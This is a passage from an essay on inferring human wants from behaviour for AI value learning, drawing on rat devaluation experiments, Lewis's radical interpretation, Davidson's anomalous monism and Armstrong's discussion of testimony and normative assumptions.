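A rat's lever pressing can reflect an old value of a food after its appetite has changed, while its attraction to a signal may follow the new appetite at once. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed as much as before unless they had previously eaten that food without being hungry. An observer trying to infer how much a rat wants the food might therefore reach different conclusions from the two behaviours. This supports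 Kokotajlo's expectation of many components better than it supports a single reward that feeds a single planner.

People also choose a food less often after eating their fill of it, even when the choice no longer delivers anything. Habits are harder to produce in people than in rats. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra practice did not make people insensitive to a change in an outcome's value. These experiments don't rule out human habits, since a few sessions in a laboratory are little practice compared with years of making coffee every morning. But an observer cannot use the rat results to determine which human actions depend on wants.

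Even the clearest of these experiments cannot exclude the minimiser. If the rats wanted to be ill and reliably did what was worst for themselves, being ill after eating the pellets would make them want the pellets more, and so press less. The experiments show that something changes with illness or lack of sodium while something else stays the same, but they do not show which direction of change counts as wanting. A thermostat has numbers printed on its dial that give this information, but a brain has no such labels.

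Experiments like these could still help with shared values. Suppose a brain signal fell whenever a food became disgusting, rose whenever an animal came to need salt, and also fell at the prospect of injury. Everyone's dislike of injury would then depend on the same component as their changeable likes and dislikes. That would be a good reason to count the dislike of injury as part of the reward, and one that comparing more people's choices could not provide.

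### Lewis: interpreting a person through their kind

Philosophers have long discussed how physical facts could determine what someone wants. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. We have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis is asking what makes the answers correct, not how we could find them in practice.

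He proposes that a correct interpretation must satisfy certain constraints. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, in its more careful version, is that a single method of learning must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. This resembles a shared planner, but it covers only how people form beliefs.

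For desires, Lewis adds a common set of basic values. These values should produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. Lewis says "approximately" because training can affect both parts. For example, Karl may have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

Lewis therefore holds constant what the method of invariance has to vary. He expects people to share values from the start, which protects him from mistaking a shared value for part of the planner. But this protection depends on assuming that Karl wants roughly what we want, and an observer who could assume that would need the method much less.

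Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, came closer to the idea of a shared planner. He had decided it was a mistake to interpret Karl alone if there were others of his kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator in which a certain state of the hardware stores a particular number in register 17. In a defective calculator, that state may not have its usual effects, but we would still say the number is in the register, because that is what the state means in calculators of that model. Similarly, the best interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for people in general, even if another scheme would fit Karl better.

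This would help with Cara, because an observer could mistake her trust in her luck for enjoyment of lottery tickets. On Lewis's approach, the observer can also examine her brain. Suppose that most people who are in a certain brain state act as if their chance of winning were one in 100. If Cara is in that state when she buys a ticket, she also believes her chance is one in 100, so her mistake is about the odds. The observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem lacks this evidence because it knows only the policy.

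Lewis's approach works only if people's brains are similar enough for one scheme to cover them. He accepts that people might differ so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. The correction would then make little difference.

According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis thought in his later work that many interpretations would fit the causes and effects of mental states equally well, so he added what he called principles of humanity to choose between them. These principles come from the ordinary understanding of people, which includes the presumption that nobody has a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Elliott also reports that Lewis compared the contents of beliefs and desires to the numbers on a temperature scale. The numbers represent how states relate to each other, but we need some fixed points to choose a scale, and the principles of humanity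 provide these for beliefs and desires.

On this view, the ordinary understanding of people partly defines the word "want", and it includes the presumption that people mostly do what serves their wants. Someone who says that Ana wants the apple, but that she and everyone else always do the opposite of what they want, has changed the meaning of the word, so the minimiser is hardly a rival hypothesis about Ana.

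Lewis anticipated a proof like Mindermann and Armstrong's. He wrote that if someone showed him that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, differing in more than the technical details of grammar, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing. This is a credo, as he called it, rather than an argument. He also accepted that some questions about desires may have no definite answer, either because several schemes are equally good or because none fits well. His example of a poor fit is a compulsive thief with confused desires. The smoker who wishes to quit may be another.

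### Davidson: no exact laws of wanting

Donald Davidson's work suggests that a shared planner could never be exact. In *Mental Events*, he argues that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining beliefs, desires and decisions. We can attribute a desire to someone only as part of a larger pattern of attitudes that makes reasonable sense, and we may have to revise any part of that pattern as new evidence arrives to keep the person intelligible. Physical descriptions do not have to meet this standard, so Davidson thinks that no exact law can connect them to mental descriptions.

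He compares attributing desires to measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to violate this rule, we could blame the measurements or decide that the sticks were not rigid. We could also give up the rule, but then we would have no use for the idea of length.

Suppose Ana picks a doughnut over an apple, an apple over a pretzel, and a pretzel over a doughnut. No fixed reward can rank the snacks in a way that fits all three choices. An observer could say that she has no definite reward for snacks, that these choices are a poor guide to what she wants, or that her tastes changed between them. We cannot tell which is right from the choices alone. If Davidson is correct, we can attribute a reward to her only if she is fairly consistent, so that consistency cannot also be something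 we discover about her planner.

Davidson accepts rough generalisations as useful and often well supported. He distinguishes those we could sharpen indefinitely in their own vocabulary from those we could make exact only by switching to another. The formula for impatience would belong to the second group. We could keep adding conditions about hunger and stress without ever completing it, and an exact law behind Ben's choice of chocolate would refer to neurons instead of patience.

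This agrees with the evidence that many tendencies take the same form across people but differ in strength, though the support is weak because we would see the same pattern if people were merely complicated. Davidson says that his case does not deserve to be called a proof. A shared planner could also be useful without being exact, like Woodward's spring.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that Davidson held that people's reasons cause their actions, so he did not treat wants as fictions. Suppose a man moves his hand, and he wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Each want would make sense of the movement, but perhaps only the wish to greet his friend caused it. There is then a fact about which want he acted on, even if no strict law would let us work it out.

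According to the encyclopedia, Davidson's argument concerns attitudes such as believing that it is raining, not sensations such as pains and tickles. A rat's appetite for salt may be closer to a sensation than to a belief. If so, his argument gives no reason to think an exact theory of that appetite is impossible, and the experiments with rats do little to refute his view of people.

### What people say about themselves

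Unlike rats, people can say which of their actions they regard as mistakes. A commenter who pointed to remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising" accepted that Mindermann and Armstrong's result would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But we know a great deal about minds that evolved in our universe, and the commenter thought even an alien's statements about its values would help. Armstrong replied that an observer would need an assumption about the speaker's honesty and would also need to know what the speaker's words referred to.

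An earlier example of his shows how much an assumption about speech can achieve. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If these statements are mere sounds, two rewards describe them: x for saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" after getting the sword, and y for doing the same after getting the phone. A maximiser who speaks this way must have x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, while a minimiser must have x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0. Neither condition includes the value of the gifts, so the person might prefer either gift.

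Suppose the observer now assumes that expressions of regret are sincere evidence of the reward. Then the person prefers the sword. But the person could still be a minimiser who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie. To test this, Armstrong lets the person act to improve their chances of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they are happy with it looks like a maximiser. The alternative is a planner that pursues gifts well but speaks badly, or the reverse. Such planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity can finally help exclude them, especially if the person behaves the same way many times.

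The assumption about regret is not always true, because people sometimes say things they don't mean to be polite. An observer needs to know when they are doing this, and the more exceptions the rule has, the less a preference for simplicity helps. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their expressions of regret were genuine. This should improve the rule, but the observer then has to trust their answers.

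Testimony still has some value as evidence. Scientists also trust instruments before they fully understand how they work, and gain confidence when different instruments agree. Suppose Ana says she wants to exercise, puts her running shoes by the door, pays a friend $20 whenever she stays in, and still watches television most evenings. An observer can explain all four facts together by supposing that she wants to exercise but often gives in to temptation, whereas one who thinks she prefers television has to explain each of the first three separately.

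Agreement of this kind helps much more with partial errors than with a complete reversal, because a single minus sign could still explain all of Ana's speech, payments and choices.

### Normative or scientific?

Armstrong's term "normative assumption" covers several quite different things.

| Assumption | What could show that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Different people share a planner | A planner fitted to some people predicts others badly |
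| Illness changes the value of a food but not how a rat pursues food | The rat also starts to pursue other foods differently |
| People's statements and choices depend on the same wants | Changing a want affects their choices but not their statements |
| To want something is to tend to seek it, not to avoid it | Nothing, because this is part of what the word means |
| A helper should serve people's wants instead of their habits | No observation alone, because this is about what the helper ought to do |

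The assumptions about shared planning, illness and speech are ordinary scientific ones. A person's behaviour alone may not establish them, but brain measurements and controlled changes to what people want could count for or against them. Scientists accept many assumptions about things they never observe directly, such as electrons, without treating them as questions of values.

The minimiser raises a question more about words than about facts. We could reverse the meaning of "want" and lose no information about Ana, as long as we also told the helper to prevent what she "wanted" instead of giving it to her. Someone might reverse only the meaning or only the instruction, which is a serious engineering problem, but it does not suggest that we don't know which snack to buy for Ana.

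It may also be possible to teach a machine the ordinary meaning. In another discussion with Armstrong, a commenter suggested that aliens could learn what "want" means from labelled examples, such as people who want to take a walk or braid their hair. Some cases would still be unclear. Armstrong has suggested that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only a simple instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. This would supply a lot of information in a few words, but it would also pass on psychologists' assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake.

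The assumption about what a helper should serve is normative, and some cases are hard. Suppose a widow still lays two places for dinner every evening. Researchers might be able to show that she does this out of habit, as a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A helper that improved on her habits would put the second plate away. But she may want it there, or she may never have thought about it and be glad, when asked, that she has kept doing it. A complete account of the processes in her brain would not establish whether a habit like this deserves respect.
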